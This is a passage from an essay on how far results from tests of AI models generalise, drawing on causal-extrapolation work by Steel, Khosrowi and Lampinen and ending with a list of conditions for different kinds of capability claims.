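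Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example that uses language skill as a proxy for age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, they will be younger than people with the same skill in the other city and may respond differently to treatment. Researchers cannot tell from data on skill whether the cities differ in age or only in how early people learn, and each case requires a different correction. They therefore need to know why the populations differ as well as how much.

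*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) adds that reweighting fails if the same factor works differently in the two places. For example, extra lessons might help pupils in one school but harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. Counting how many pupils take extra lessons in each school would not correct for this difference.

### The extrapolator's circle

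Researchers can't easily know whether the success rates or causes are the same in an untested setting. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To show that a test system resembles the target, researchers seem to need the same knowledge of the target that the test was meant to provide.

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book on the subject and explains Steel's answer, comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the test system, then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. A late stage that every effect must pass through is especially informative, because a relevant difference earlier in the chain should show up there.

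Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically give them to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The early stages were similar, but mice then made it harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better model, and the researchers did not need to trace the whole process in a living person.

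Khosrowi argues that this method is less useful for predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. Free mosquito nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them for fishing. In a region where nobody has had a net, existing records cannot show how people will use them. He suggests testing parts of the process, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents what they would do with a net.

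Researchers who study AI systems can often escape the circle more easily, because testing the whole system is expensive but not forbidden. In the twenty-step example, thirty complete runs would estimate the success rate with a standard error of at most about 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise for a good estimate, but usually enough to tell 36 per cent from 60 or 95. Researchers could also check the intermediate steps to see whether errors cluster or get repaired, then use cheap component tests to predict the effect of further improvements. They cannot test a model that nobody has built yet, so a prediction about a much larger model is more like the mosquito-net case.

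### Skills learned alone and together

Comparing mechanisms doesn't help if the skill works in a fundamentally different way in the target system. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that a system that learns many tasks from rich experience may solve each of them quite differently from a system that learns only one.

He supports this with controlled experiments. In one, led by Felix Hill, agents that learned a language in an interactive three-dimensional world understood new combinations of words perfectly, while agents that learned the same language from images did much worse. In another, by Raventós, Paul and colleagues, transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Networks trained on few different problems behaved as if no others existed, but above a certain level of variety, they came close to the best possible answers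 on new problems.

Lampinen also warns researchers against designing tests around their own theories. Someone who believes that people think by logical inference may write logic puzzles and find that a logic program solves them well. Its success does not explain how people recognise when a problem calls for logic, which matters in most of life. He recommends varying the model and the test one at a time. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which he wrote with Wilka Carvalho, reviews evidence that realistic settings change how people see, learn, remember and make moral judgements.

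The objection is serious when researchers train a network on one artificial task and then draw conclusions about how language models work, but it is weaker when they test a model that has already had broad training. One reader replied to Lampinen that people in laboratory experiments have had a lifetime of varied experience, so artificial images can show how a visual system shaped by that experience works. Similarly, an isolated task can reveal a skill that a language model learned during broad training. The task may still remove cues that the model normally uses, so the result may not hold in ordinary text.

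Lampinen's evidence is also a good reason to keep doing small experiments. The regression problems were artificial, and they could not support his argument if such experiments revealed nothing about broader learning. Researchers can vary the breadth of training in a small experiment and measure whether the skill changes. Lampinen accepts toy problems as a useful start, provided that researchers connect them to models that can do a realistic range of tasks. Researchers can also keep the material realistic and change one thing at a time, for example by altering a single date in a real contract and checking whether the model's answer about the deadline changes correctly.

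### Conditions for each kind of claim

These conditions start with those for the easiest claims to support.

1. The model succeeded by using the skill, not by remembering the answers or exploiting a fault in the scoring. A possibility claim about the model needs little else, because one genuine success is enough.
2. The larger system gives the part the information, time and kind of input it had in the test. A possibility claim about the whole system needs this too, unless someone has seen the whole system succeed.
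3. Researchers tuned all the competitors with equal care and included the stages of training they would have in use. Ranking claims need this.
4. The same competitor wins on every kind of question, or researchers know the mixture in use and reweight the scores. Ranking claims need this as well.
5. The test covers every kind of question that occurs in use, the success rate on each kind stays the same, and researchers know the mixture. Level claims need all of this.
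6. Researchers have measured how errors combine and how often the system repairs them. Level claims about long tasks or systems with several parts need this, and so do ranking claims if the competitors differ in how well they recover.
7. A comparison of mechanisms, or a record of successful predictions on similar systems, connects the test system to the target. Ranking and level claims need this when the target is much larger or has had different training.
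8. The failure persists through every plausible change in training, prompts and settings, or follows from a proof whose assumptions hold for the target. Limit claims about a part need this.
9. Every way of getting the result depends on the part that fails. Limit claims about a whole system need this in addition, because a language model that cannot multiply large numbers can still be part of a system that uses a calculator.
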